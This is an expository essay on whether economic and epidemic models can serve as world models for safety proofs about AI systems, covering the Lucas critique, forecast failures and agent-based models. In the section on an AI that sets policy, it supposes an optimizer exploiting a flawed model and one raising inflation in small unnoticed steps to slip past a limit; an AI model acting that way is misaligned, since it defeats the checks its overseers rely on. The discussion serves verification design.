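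In his *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"* (2008), Schorfheide estimated a similar model separately for three periods. The share of firms unable to reconsider their prices in a given quarter was 78% in 1955–1969, 57% in the 1970s and 79% in 1987–2004. Yet the trade-off between inflation and output after a surprise change in interest rates was about the same in all three periods, within the uncertainty of the estimates. A parameter can therefore be unstable without much changing the answer to a particular policy question. Schorfheide also found that a parameter for people's willingness to work rose and fell with the tax rate on wages, though it should be among the parameters least affected by policy. Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, found drift in most of a DSGE model's parameters.

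### How much the critique matters in practice

The 1970s are less clear evidence for Lucas than textbooks suggest. According to Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, Keynesian economists replied at the time that their models' parameters had stayed stable through the decade, and they dismissed the critique as a general principle with little relevance to practical modeling. In Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez's model, the Federal Reserve's growing tolerance of inflation accounts for at most 40 to 50% of the rise in inflation, and unfavorable economic shocks explain much of the rest.

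Later studies disagree as well. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts Rudebusch, who in 2005 found the critique to be of modest importance for models of monetary policy, with Lindé, who had argued in 2001 that a standard test can't detect its effects in small samples. Lindé's objection is hard to overcome by waiting for more data, because learning how coefficients vary with policy requires observing many policies. Estrella and Fuhrer had 128 quarters of data but only three policy changes.

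*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) recounts a more practical defense of the older methods. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha argued that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, and Eric Leeper and Zha made a similar case. Until people notice, the old coefficients remain a good guide. If the government in the invented economy raises inflation from 2% to 2.2%, the fitted line predicts 4.9% unemployment. Even if people noticed at once, unemployment would be 5%, so the error is at most 0.1 percentage points.

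Lucas had anticipated part of this defense. He wrote that some policies change behavior immediately, such as an income-tax surcharge announced as temporary. And even if the coefficients shift slowly, the government should still consider the eventual harm. The defense works best for a policy that is small, unannounced and brief, which excludes most reforms that people want to evaluate.

### Learning from policy surprises

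A larger change requires some way to account for expectations. Sims and Zha estimate how the economy responded to past surprises, when the central bank departed from its usual rule. They then imagine a new surprise in every period, each just large enough to move the interest rate to where a different rule would have put it. Wolf points out in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals* that people in this calculation always expect the central bank to return to its old rule in the next period, whereas people who knew about the new rule would expect it to continue.

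McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, correct this by combining surprises that move the interest rate immediately with surprise news about where it will be later. Suppose a new rule would raise the rate by 1 point this quarter and by half a point next quarter (the numbers are again invented). Suppose also that, in past data, an immediate one-point surprise lowers output this quarter by 0.3%, and news of a one-point rise next quarter lowers it by 0.4%. Adding half of the news to the full immediate surprise gives a fall of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5%. People now expect the same interest rates as they would under the new rule, so they behave the same way. Sims and Zha's method would give only 0.3%, because nobody would yet know about the second rise.

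McKay and Wolf prove that this gives the right answer under two main conditions. People must care only about the expected path of the interest rate, not about whether a rule or a surprise produced it. A shock twice as large must also have twice the effect on the economy. Many modern models meet both conditions, including some in which households differ or aren't fully rational. The first condition fails if the central bank knows things the public doesn't, because people then look for clues about the economy in its decisions, and what a decision reveals depends on the rule. Because of the second condition, the method suits changes in how a central bank responds to shocks but not changes in its inflation target. It therefore can't be used to evaluate the choice the Phillips curve seemed to offer, a permanently higher rate of inflation.

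For an exact answer, the method also needs evidence on a separate kind of policy surprise for each future period, which nobody has. McKay and Wolf had evidence on two kinds, so they looked for the closest approximation. For one kind of investment shock, they could reproduce several alternative policy rules fairly accurately, but not a fixed interest rate.

Caravello, McKay and Wolf find in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* (2026) that existing evidence is enough to evaluate changes in near-term interest rates, because past policy surprises mostly moved those rates. For more persistent changes, economists still need a model to extrapolate. In the 2024 version, they report that adding differences between households to the model hardly alters this extrapolation, but adding departures from rational behavior does. The estimated effects of lasting policy changes therefore depend on how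 people form expectations, which is the question Lucas raised.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. People often confuse this observation, now called *Goodhart's law*, with the Lucas critique because the Phillips curve illustrates both. The critique is narrower because it concerns one particular cause, which is that people change their decisions because they expect a different policy. It applies even if nobody is trying to control a statistic. For example, Hall and Jorgenson's tax-credit estimates fail because firms care how long the credit will last.

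Goodhart's law can hold without any change in people's decisions. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by running the heater harder on cold days. Someone who recorded only the heating and the room temperature would find no relation between them and might conclude that the heater does nothing. In 2020, McLeay and Tenreyro made a similar argument about the Phillips curve, which had appeared to flatten. If a central bank offsets every change in demand that would move inflation, the curve disappears from the data even though it still exists in the economy. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* treats this as an example of the Lucas critique, because a new policy rule changed the estimated slope. But the mechanism is closer to Goodhart's, since the estimated slope would change even if households and firms made decisions exactly as before.

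Better assumptions about expectations may fix a model that fails because of the Lucas critique, but they can't recover a relation that successful control has removed from the data. To estimate that relation, the modeler needs data from periods when control failed or when someone deliberately varied the policy.

### An AI that sets policy

If an AI system sets monetary policy and a verifier has to prove that unemployment will stay below some limit, the world model must be right about every policy the AI could adopt, including those no government has tried. Optimization makes this harder because it favors policies that the model predicts will have good outcomes, whether or not the predictions are true. If the world model were the line fitted to the invented economy, an AI minimizing unemployment would choose 12% inflation, where the line gives zero unemployment. The proof would be valid, but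 unemployment would return to 5% as soon as people expected 12% inflation.

A policy-invariant world model would instead contain θ(λ), which describes how people's behavior varies with the AI's policy. Lucas thought that economists could estimate this only for rules that people understand, and that policymakers who want to forecast the public's response must take the public "into their confidence". An AI that follows a short published formula could meet this requirement. If the AI is a neural network that its developers retrain every few months, people have to infer its policy from its decisions, and they will also form expectations about the next version. λ then has to describe the whole procedure by which the AI and its developers choose a policy, much as Grossman proposed for human policymakers. McKay and Wolf's shortcut would probably not be available, because an AI with better data than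 the public would reveal something about the economy every time it acted.

A verifier can rely on weaker assumptions if the AI's choices are limited. In the invented economy, suppose the AI must keep inflation between 1% and 3%, and people's expectations stay within the same range. Actual and expected inflation then differ by at most 2 points, so unemployment stays between 4% and 6% however people form their expectations. The proof still needs the 5 and the 0.5 to be policy-invariant, but only over a narrow range, which past data may cover. The limit has to apply to the level of inflation and not only to each change, because an AI that could raise inflation by 0.2 points at a time, too little for most people to notice, could take it from 2% to 6% in twenty steps.

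## How well economists have forecast recessions and inflation

Predicting the effects of a policy that nobody has tried is especially hard. Forecasting next year's growth under familiar policies should be easier, and economists have published such forecasts for decades, so we can check them against what happened. A world model that contains an economy must at least be able to make such forecasts, because the verifier needs the probability of a very bad year.

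### Recessions in 63 countries

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defined a recession as any year in which output fell, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years. The forecasts were averages across private forecasters, which the firm Consensus Economics collected monthly.

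| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Average error in recession years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | −5.9 |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | −4.8 |
| April, same year | 84 | 27 | −2.0 |
| October, same year | 118 | 33 | −0.4 |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better, predicting 6 of the 153 recessions in April of the year before. The results were similar for recessions that did not follow a currency or debt crisis. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a longer count of IMF forecasts, by an economist named Brigden, that showed a worse record. The IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year they occurred.

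These counts make forecasters look somewhat worse than they are. Someone who sees a 30% chance of recession will usually still forecast positive growth, because that is the most likely outcome. If we pick out the worst years afterwards, even an ideal forecaster would be too optimistic about them on average. But an ideal forecaster would not keep revising in the same direction, and An and colleagues found that forecasts came down in a series of small steps. Forecasters were also slow to recognize booms. In December of a boom year, their growth forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low.

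### The Great Recession

The US recession of 2007–09 fell far outside published forecast ranges. According to *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011), staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast in October 2007 that the economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008. Past errors implied a 70% chance that growth would be between 1.3% and 3.9%. Output fell by 3.3%. The first official estimates showed a much smaller fall, which made the forecast look less bad at the time. Unemployment figures are not revised in the same way, and the staff's April 2008 forecast for unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points too low, when 70% of such forecasts should have been within 0.7 points.

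If forecast errors were normally distributed, that would be a six-standard-deviation miss, expected about once in a billion forecasts. Potter calls the assumption of normality erroneous. The range also came from errors made between 1986 and 2006, mostly during the *Great Moderation*, a period of unusually mild business cycles. *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession* (Ng and Tambalotti, 2012) uses a standard macroeconomic model to measure how much those calm years contributed to making the Great Recession look nearly impossible.

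The New York staff worried about a downturn, but they did not put the probability of a recession as deep as the actual one above 15% until November 2008. When the economist Robert Barro saw this type of calculation, he pointed out that US share prices had fallen as far as share prices had in countries that later had depressions. Including this link between share prices and depressions in the calculation raised the probability to about one half.

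### The inflation of 2021–23

In a May 2021 survey, 36 US forecasters gave a median prediction of 2.3% for that year's core inflation, which excludes food and energy. As a group, they put the probability that it would exceed 4% at 0.5%. FA Magazine's *Why Did Almost Nobody See Inflation Coming?* reports that it was heading for 4.5%. The predictions that members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee made for the end of 2023 were too high. They ranged from 3.6% to 4.5%, according to a column in Addis Fortune, and the outcome was 3.2%.

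The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), measured accuracy by *root mean squared error*, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. The Bank's error for inflation one year ahead rose from 0.64 percentage points in 2015–19 to 4.60 between mid-2021 and the autumn of 2023. Over the later period, the European Central Bank's error was 4.99 and the Bank of Canada's was 3.07. Private forecasters of British inflation had an error of 4.67, and their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank of England's.

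That correlation limits how much a verifier can gain by consulting more forecasters. Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes, though it does remove mistakes that differ from person to person. Weitz (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd?*, found that American finance chiefs disagree about growth three times as much as professional forecasters do, yet the finance chiefs' average forecast is just as accurate.

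British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above mid-2021 forecasts. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of that error to energy prices that rose after the forecasts were made, and most of the rest to other global factors. These shocks do not fully explain why inflation then stayed high. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that the Bank also reacted too slowly, since it could have used a run of growing errors in the same direction to correct the trend in its forecasts. Koch and Noureldin (2024), in *How we missed the inflation surge*, found that the IMF was similarly slow to revise its forecasts.

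### Models, judgment and naive forecasts

The Bank uses statistical models for the first two quarters of its forecast. For later quarters it relies on COMPASS, a structural model of the DSGE type described in the previous section, and staff and policymakers adjust the results by judgment. The 2026 evaluation compared these published forecasts with four alternatives: an *autoregression*, which predicts a variable from its own past values; a *Bayesian vector autoregression* (BVAR), which does this for many variables together; COMPASS without the judgment; and an average of outside forecasts. The table gives each alternative's typical error in forecasting inflation in 2015–25, divided by the Bank's, so a number above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

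| Horizon | Autoregression | BVAR | COMPASS alone | Outside forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.1 | – |
| 1 year ahead | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 years ahead | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 years ahead | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Fresh data and judgment improve forecasts a great deal for the current quarter and slightly for a year ahead, but not beyond that. The results for growth are similar. For unemployment in the current quarter, though, the autoregression's error was less than a third of the Bank's, partly because the Bank had assumed that the government would end its pandemic furlough scheme on the announced dates. COMPASS's small advantage at two and three years may come partly from hindsight, because the Bank tested a version of the model that it had revised after the energy shock to treat energy better.

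An even simpler benchmark is the *random walk*, which predicts that inflation will stay where it is. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) found that in 2019–23 the random walk's average error a year ahead was 3.1 points, compared with the Bank's 2.4. Three years ahead, the errors were 3.6 for the random walk, 3.1 for the Bank and 2.9 for an autoregression. The Bank had done much better in 2014–18, when its three-year error was 0.9 points and the random walk's was 2.2. Its long-range forecasts stay close to the 2% inflation target, which is a good guess in calm years. Coroneo explains that naive methods are hard to beat consistently because economic relations change, partly for the reason Lucas gave, and because complicated models tend to fit old patterns too closely.

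Structural models can forecast about as well as experts. The New York Fed's *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) reports that the bank's DSGE model was about as accurate as private forecasters after the Great Recession, and predicted growth better than the median member of the Federal Reserve's committee.

### Whether the uncertainty was honest

A verifier could work with inaccurate forecasts if forecasters knew how inaccurate they were. The New York Fed's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) tested this for US forecasters from 1982 to 2022 by dividing each squared error by the variance the forecaster had implied. This ratio should average one if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it averaged between two and four, so errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as forecasters expected. At shorter horizons it averaged below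 one, so forecasters were more accurate than they thought. The estimates are imprecise, and for inflation they are consistent with an average of one at every horizon.

According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), a study of 16,559 US forecasts since 1968 found that forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were certain, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

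The Bank of England used to publish *fan charts*, whose shaded bands show the probability of different outcomes. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found the bands fairly well calibrated for inflation but less so for growth. Quantile regressions, which estimate the bad end of the distribution directly from variables such as financial conditions and credit growth, did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

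Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England replace its fan charts with alternative scenarios, which soon became useful in 2026. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) forecast that inflation would fall to around 2% from April. Its *Monetary Policy Report April 2026* (2026) raised the near-term forecast because of energy costs and set out three scenarios, including one with much higher oil and gas prices. Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) links that risk to the war in Iran.

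A set of scenarios without probabilities is a nondeterministic model of the economy, and it fails if it leaves out what actually happens. Forecasters often make such omissions. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16% had named the event that later moved markets.

### Language models that may know the answer

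A language model trained on recent text has probably already read about the recessions and inflation that researchers ask it to forecast. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) tests for this bias by measuring how much macroeconomic forecasts change when the prompt changes. No model passed, so the models' accuracy on past data is a poor guide to how well they would forecast the future.

*Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of the 2021 inflation, tries to work around a model's knowledge of the outcome by giving the same model different personas and comparing their forecasts. If that knowledge shifts every persona's forecast equally, it doesn't affect the differences between them. The shifts would be unequal if a persona who remembers the inflation of the 1970s led the model to recall articles comparing that decade with 2021. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) instead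 estimates how likely a model is to have learned each outcome in training, then tests whether that knowledge affects its forecasts.

The most thorough precaution is to keep the outcomes out of the training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve small models trained from scratch, with yearly data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. In tests on stock returns, models that had seen text from the outcome period had a statistically significant advantage. The same precaution would allow only a weak test of recession forecasts, because there are so few recessions. *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (Crump and Gospodinov, 2025) counts only twelve in the United States since the Second World War, and just one of them, in 2020, falls between the first and last DatedGPT cutoffs.

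### Why a safety bound depends on rare outcomes

Most of these comparisons measure average accuracy, which is what a business needs if small errors cost it money every year. A safety proof may depend on a single rare outcome. Suppose an AI system manages a bank's lending, and the bank stays solvent unless growth falls below −2%. The specification allows at most a 2% chance of insolvency in a given year. Forecast growth is 2% (these numbers are invented).

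If the forecast is 2% growth and forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, growth of −2% is 2.2 standard deviations below the forecast. The probability of anything worse is about 1.3%, and the system meets the specification. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the probability is about 9%, and the system fails. The forecast's average error doesn't depend on which standard deviation the verifier uses, so ranking forecasters by that error can't show whether the bank is safe. The difference between the two standard deviations isn't extreme, since 3 is about 1.7 times 1.8, which is within the range of overconfidence that the New York Fed estimated for longer horizons.

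Bekaert, Engstrom and Ermolov (2024), in *Uncertainty and the Economy*, find that shocks to demand have two components, one normally distributed and one skewed toward bad outcomes, and that the Great Moderation came partly from a decline in the normally distributed one. Typical forecast errors can therefore shrink while the danger of a severe recession remains. A few decades of data would be enough to estimate the standard deviation if errors were normal and the economy never changed, but these findings conflict with both assumptions.

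Suppose instead that growth averages 2% in nineteen years out of twenty and −4% in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in both kinds of year. Someone with data only from ordinary years would put the probability of growth below −2% at about 0.4%, but the true probability is about 5%. If the years are independent, there is more than a one-in-three chance that two decades will pass without a bad year.

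*November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) reports that in November 2026 US forecasters expected continued growth and gave a low probability to a contraction. Another year of growth would be only weak evidence that this probability was accurate. A cautious verifier could require the lending system to meet its specification for every standard deviation from 1.8 to 3 points and for some skewed distributions, but the bank would then have to hold more capital or lend less.

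### Defenses of economic models

Economists can reply that a model that forecasts badly can still be useful for choosing policy. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a higher interest rate lowers inflation by half a point, and then an energy shock adds 8 points whichever rate the central bank chooses. The inflation forecast is wrong by 8 points, but the comparison between the two rates is still right. A proof could use such a model to show that one policy leads to lower inflation than another, but to show that inflation stays below a fixed limit, it would also have to assume a limit on energy prices.

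Conditional forecasts can fail too. In a reply to comments on his article, Potter wrote that very few economists at government agencies and large banks who assumed there would be a recession predicted how deep it would be. The assumptions may also be poor. In November 2022, the Bank of England forecast a long, mild recession that never came, and Bernanke attributes the error partly to assumptions the Bank takes from outside. One of these is that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, but Coroneo shows that this path has been a bad predictor of what the Bank does.

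Another defense is that nobody could have foreseen a pandemic or a war, so failing to predict one does not refute a model of how the economy works. That is fair, though it applies better to some failures than others. In a later speech, *Models only get you so far*, Potter said that numerous warning signs had been available before 2008. For a safety proof, it matters little whether anyone could have predicted the date of a shock. An engineer designing a bridge needs to know how strong an earthquake could be, but not when it will come. Similarly, the proof's world model must include the possibility of large shocks, with a probability or a maximum size, and the forecasters of 2007 and 2021 underestimated both the probability and the size.

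The last defense is reflexivity, meaning that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A forecast of recession may prompt a government or central bank to prevent it, which makes a useful forecast look wrong. If this happened often, we would see many warnings followed by growth. Among consensus forecasts made in April of the year before, An and colleagues found only 8 recession warnings followed by growth, compared with 148 recessions that came without a warning. Some warnings may have prevented recessions before they reached the published averages, but prevention can't explain why forecasters missed the recessions that happened. A proof that relies on prevention also has to include the people who would act on the warning, and show that they would act in time.

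In 2009, US regulators tested whether large banks had enough capital to keep operating in a recession longer and deeper than the consensus expected, without forecasting that one would happen. They reasoned that well-capitalized banks would also make such a recession less likely. A proof that banks survive every recession up to a given depth does not need the probability of a recession, but someone still has to choose the depth. If regulators had chosen a depth in April 2008 that the New York Fed's staff thought had a 15% chance of being exceeded, the recession that followed would have exceeded it.

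## Agent-based models of an economy and of an epidemic

Most of the forecasting models that missed the Great Recession describe an economy through a few totals, such as output and inflation. An *agent-based model* instead simulates many people or firms that follow stated rules, and the totals result from their actions. This is attractive for a safety proof because an AI system affects particular people and firms before it affects GDP. An agent-based model of the Austrian economy and one of the Covid-19 epidemic in Britain both have public records that we can check.

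### From individual rules to totals

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors who watch each other. One withdraws her money whatever the others do, one withdraws after seeing one withdrawal, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Each withdrawal triggers the next until all 100 have withdrawn. If the depositor who was waiting for one withdrawal waits for two instead, the run stops after one person, even though a survey would find the average depositor almost unchanged. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave this example in 1978, with rioters instead of depositors.

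The depositors are the agents, and they interact by watching each other. Each one's rule is to withdraw after a certain number of others have, and that number is the depositor's threshold. The modeler also has to *calibrate* the model, or choose its numbers to match data. Nobody knows every depositor's threshold, so the modeler might draw thresholds at random from a distribution that fits a survey, run the simulation, and repeat with new draws. If 130 of 500 simulations end in a bank run (an invented figure), the estimated probability of a run is about 26%.

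### Austria, one agent per person

According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), the first agent-based model of a national economy to use real data was probably Barbara Bergmann's, in 1974. The most influential one so far is the model of Austria in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023). It has an agent for each of 4.7 million economically active people and 4.1 million inactive ones, as well as firms in 62 industries, a government, a bank and a central bank.

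Each simulated period is a quarter of a year. Firms and households first forecast output and inflation by extrapolating from past values. Firms use these forecasts to set prices and production. They then borrow from the bank, hire from the available workers in random order, and combine labor, machines and materials in fixed proportions. Customers choose firms at random, but are more likely to visit firms that are large or have low prices. A firm goes bankrupt if its debts exceed its assets. Its workers and suppliers then lose income, the bank loses its loan, and other firms may go bankrupt as a result.

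Most of the model's numbers come from official statistics. Input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, give the proportions in which firms combine materials. Households in the model spend 94% of their disposable income on consumption, a share chosen to reproduce the national total.

Poledna and colleagues ran the simulation 500 times from each of 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019 and used the average of each set of runs as the forecast. They compared these forecasts with those of a DSGE model and three statistical models: an autoregression, a vector autoregression (VAR) and a vector error correction model (VECM). A VECM is a VAR that also lets variables return to long-run relations with one another. The table gives typical percentage errors in forecasting the level of Austria's GDP, calculated from their results.

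| Horizon | Autoregression | VAR | VECM | DSGE | Agent-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 year | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 2 years | 2.12 | 4.06 | 1.34 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| 3 years | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.97 |

These results support Poledna and colleagues' claim that their model can compete with standard ones, but they don't show that simulating 8.8 million people improves the forecast. The agent-based model has half the VAR's error at three years, but so does an autoregression, which simulates no people. The VECM has the smallest error at every horizon. With so few quarters to test, none of the differences in GDP error between the agent-based model and the autoregression or the VAR is statistically significant.

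The test was also easier than real forecasting. Austria's input-output tables appear four to five years late, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The test period falls between the Great Recession and the pandemic, so it contains no deep recession.

When Poledna and colleagues gave the model the actual path of exports, imports and government spending, its three-year error fell from about 3.0% to 1.3%. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from outside the simulated population. Large errors can also go unnoticed in the model's detailed results. Its three-year error for real estate was 3.7 times that of a VAR, though the official output of that sector depends on how statisticians estimate rents.

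In April 2020, the team used the model to project the effects of Austria's first lockdown. They assumed that the lockdown would last until mid-May, that about 65% of companies would put staff on subsidized short hours, and that trade would follow an outside forecaster's pandemic scenario. The simulated economy shrank by slightly more than 6% in 2020, compared with 6.6% for the real one. The close match is impressive for such an early projection, but it is partly luck, because Austria locked down again in November.

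### The model's successors

Researchers have since adapted the approach to other countries. The Bank of Canada developed *CANVAS* (2022) to complement the two large models it mainly uses for projections. Like the Austrian model, *CANVAS* forecasts about as well as a VAR and a DSGE model. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025) built a version for Italy in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) covers 38 countries and reports smaller errors than the original model, thanks to more realistic rules, more detailed data and more systematic calibration. But every model tested in the paper predicted Austrian investment badly between 2015 and 2018.

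The case for agent-based models rests more on crises than on ordinary years. Hommes and Poledna point out in *Forecasting economic crises* that economists usually solve DSGE models using a linear approximation around a steady state, which suppresses the feedback loops that produce a crisis. An agent-based simulation can keep those loops, such as one bankruptcy causing another. Axtell and Farmer (2025) also stress in their review, *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, that these models can relax the conventional assumptions of economics. But there are few crises on which to test this advantage, and a model that can produce a chain of bankruptcies may still give it the wrong probability.

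### CovidSim and the 510,000 deaths

On March 16, 2020, researchers at Imperial College London published results from CovidSim, a simulation they had adapted from an influenza model. In the simulation, described in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), agents live in households placed according to population density and meet others at home, at school, at work and in the community. About a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere. Each infected person initially infects 2.4 others on average (the *reproduction number*), and 0.9% of infected people die. Government measures reduce infections by changing how many people the agents meet.

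| Measure | Assumed compliance | Assumed change in contacts |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms isolate for 7 days | 70% of households | Outside the home: −75% |
| Their households quarantine for 14 days | 50% of households | Community: −75%; household: doubled |
| People over 70 keep their distance | 75% | Work: −50%; household: +25%; other: −75% |
| Everyone keeps their distance | All households | Work: −25%; household: +25%; other, except school: −75% |
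| Schools and universities close | All schools, 75% of universities | Students' households: +50%; community: +25% |

With no measures and no change in behavior, the simulation gave about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Isolation, household quarantine and distancing by the over-70s for about three months would halve the deaths, but the peak need for intensive care would still be eight times what hospitals could provide. Ferguson and colleagues simulated another policy that switched school closures and general distancing on when weekly intensive-care admissions passed a threshold and off when they fell again. Isolation and household quarantine stayed in force throughout. This policy gave 8,700 to 39,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years, depending on the threshold, with distancing in force 71 to 78% of the time.

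Ferguson and colleagues called the conditions behind the figure of 510,000 unlikely and expected people to change their behavior even without government orders, so the figure was not a forecast. They mainly concluded that only the stricter policies would keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. Varying the reproduction number from 2.0 to 2.6 or the death rate from 0.25% to 1% hardly changed the ranking of policies. But comparing outcomes under a policy with those in a population that never becomes cautious overstates the policy's effect, since some people would have stayed at home anyway.

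The numbers of deaths were much less certain than the ranking, because an 8% error in one input can more than double the result. Over ten rounds of infection, cases grow about sixfold if each infected person infects 1.2 others and almost fourteenfold if each infects 1.3.

Researchers outside Imperial later measured this effect in CovidSim itself. From the code's 940 parameters, they selected 19 that strongly affected the results, gave each a plausible range, and ran the simulation 3,000 times for each of two scenarios that included every measure except special distancing for the over-70s. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which averaged about 20% for the inputs. The simulation amplified this about threefold in the stricter scenario, to 61% for deaths, and about twofold in the looser one, to 39%. Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario.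 The 3,000 runs averaged almost twice that, and a few produced five or six times as many.

Three inputs explained half to two-thirds of the variation: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effect of distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate. The last two describe behavior. Recorded UK deaths started rising earlier than in either scenario, and neither range of results captured them well. The government never adopted the report's rule for switching measures on and off, so this comparison is not a clean test of the projections, but the late rise in simulated deaths was an error in the model.

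### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast states what will happen, while a *scenario projection* states what would happen under specified conditions. A mismatch with the actual outcome always counts against a forecast, but it counts against a scenario projection only if the conditions held. The modelers who advised England's government on lifting restrictions in 2021 make this distinction in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, describing their results as plausible scenarios. Because conditions never hold exactly, modelers can use the distinction to excuse any inaccurate projection.

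The United States set up a separate public project for each kind of prediction. One of these, the Forecast Hub, collected weekly forecasts from many teams using many methods, not only agent-based models. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models' short-term forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks. Individual models varied widely in accuracy, and a combination of all eligible forecasts outperformed every contributing model.

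The Scenario Modeling Hub projected the course of COVID-19 in the US months ahead. Each round usually had four scenarios, for example high or low vaccination combined with a more or less contagious variant. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, evaluated the scenarios' assumptions and the projections separately. New variants made the assumptions badly wrong in 7 of the 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average. They tested the projections only in the scenarios and weeks closest to reality, which were 31% of the total. The combined projections gave ranges meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time, but these contained it about 80% of the time, and the typical individual model's ranges only about 40%.

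In 5 of the 11 rounds with assumptions about vaccination, the share of people who actually got vaccinated also fell outside the range the scenarios covered, either at the end of the period or for most of it. In the three rounds with scenarios for distancing and similar measures, Howerton and colleagues couldn't assess whether the assumptions had been right. A safety proof that depends on how far people reduce their contacts would need data on those reductions.

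### People who become cautious as deaths rise

Only 7 of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated explicitly assumed that distancing and other behavior would change during the forecast period. The reason to include such changes is easy to see in a small invented model. Suppose people reduce their contacts as weekly deaths D rise, so that the reproduction number is

R = 2.4 / (1 + kD)

where k measures how strongly people react. The epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1, so if we ignore immunity, deaths settle where 1 + kD = 2.4. If 1,000 weekly deaths are enough to halve contagion, k is 0.001 and deaths settle at 1,400 a week. If people react half as strongly, deaths settle at 2,800. Leaving out the reaction altogether would give a single tall peak instead of a long plateau.

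Nobody can measure k before people start dying, and it may fall as the public tires of staying home. Deaths also lag infections by weeks, so people react to an epidemic that has already grown, and infections can rise and fall in waves. *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) reports that, in a more detailed model, a small reaction could delay the peak by up to 50%. Because a frightening forecast can itself make people cautious, as Cramer and colleagues note, k may also depend on what the modelers publish.

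### Can the data identify the rules?

Economists have long objected that once people in a model no longer make the best possible choices, they could follow endless other rules. Christopher Sims called this the "wilderness of bounded rationality" in 1980. With enough free parameters, a modeler can reproduce almost any pattern, so matching past booms and recessions is weak evidence for a model. Poledna and colleagues reply that they take most parameters directly from statistics, use simple rules, and test the model on data not used to fit it. This is a good answer to the charge of overfitting, but it doesn't show that the rules are right.

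*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) shows why with another model of Austria, which uses similar input-output data but very different agents, including firms that enter the market, compete and fail. This model forecast GDP about as well as the other one, with about one 183,000th as many simulated steps. The paper concludes that most of the accuracy comes from the input-output table and little from the behavior rules. The accuracy of the GDP forecasts therefore gives a verifier almost no evidence about which set of rules to trust for predicting how people will respond to an AI system's new policy.

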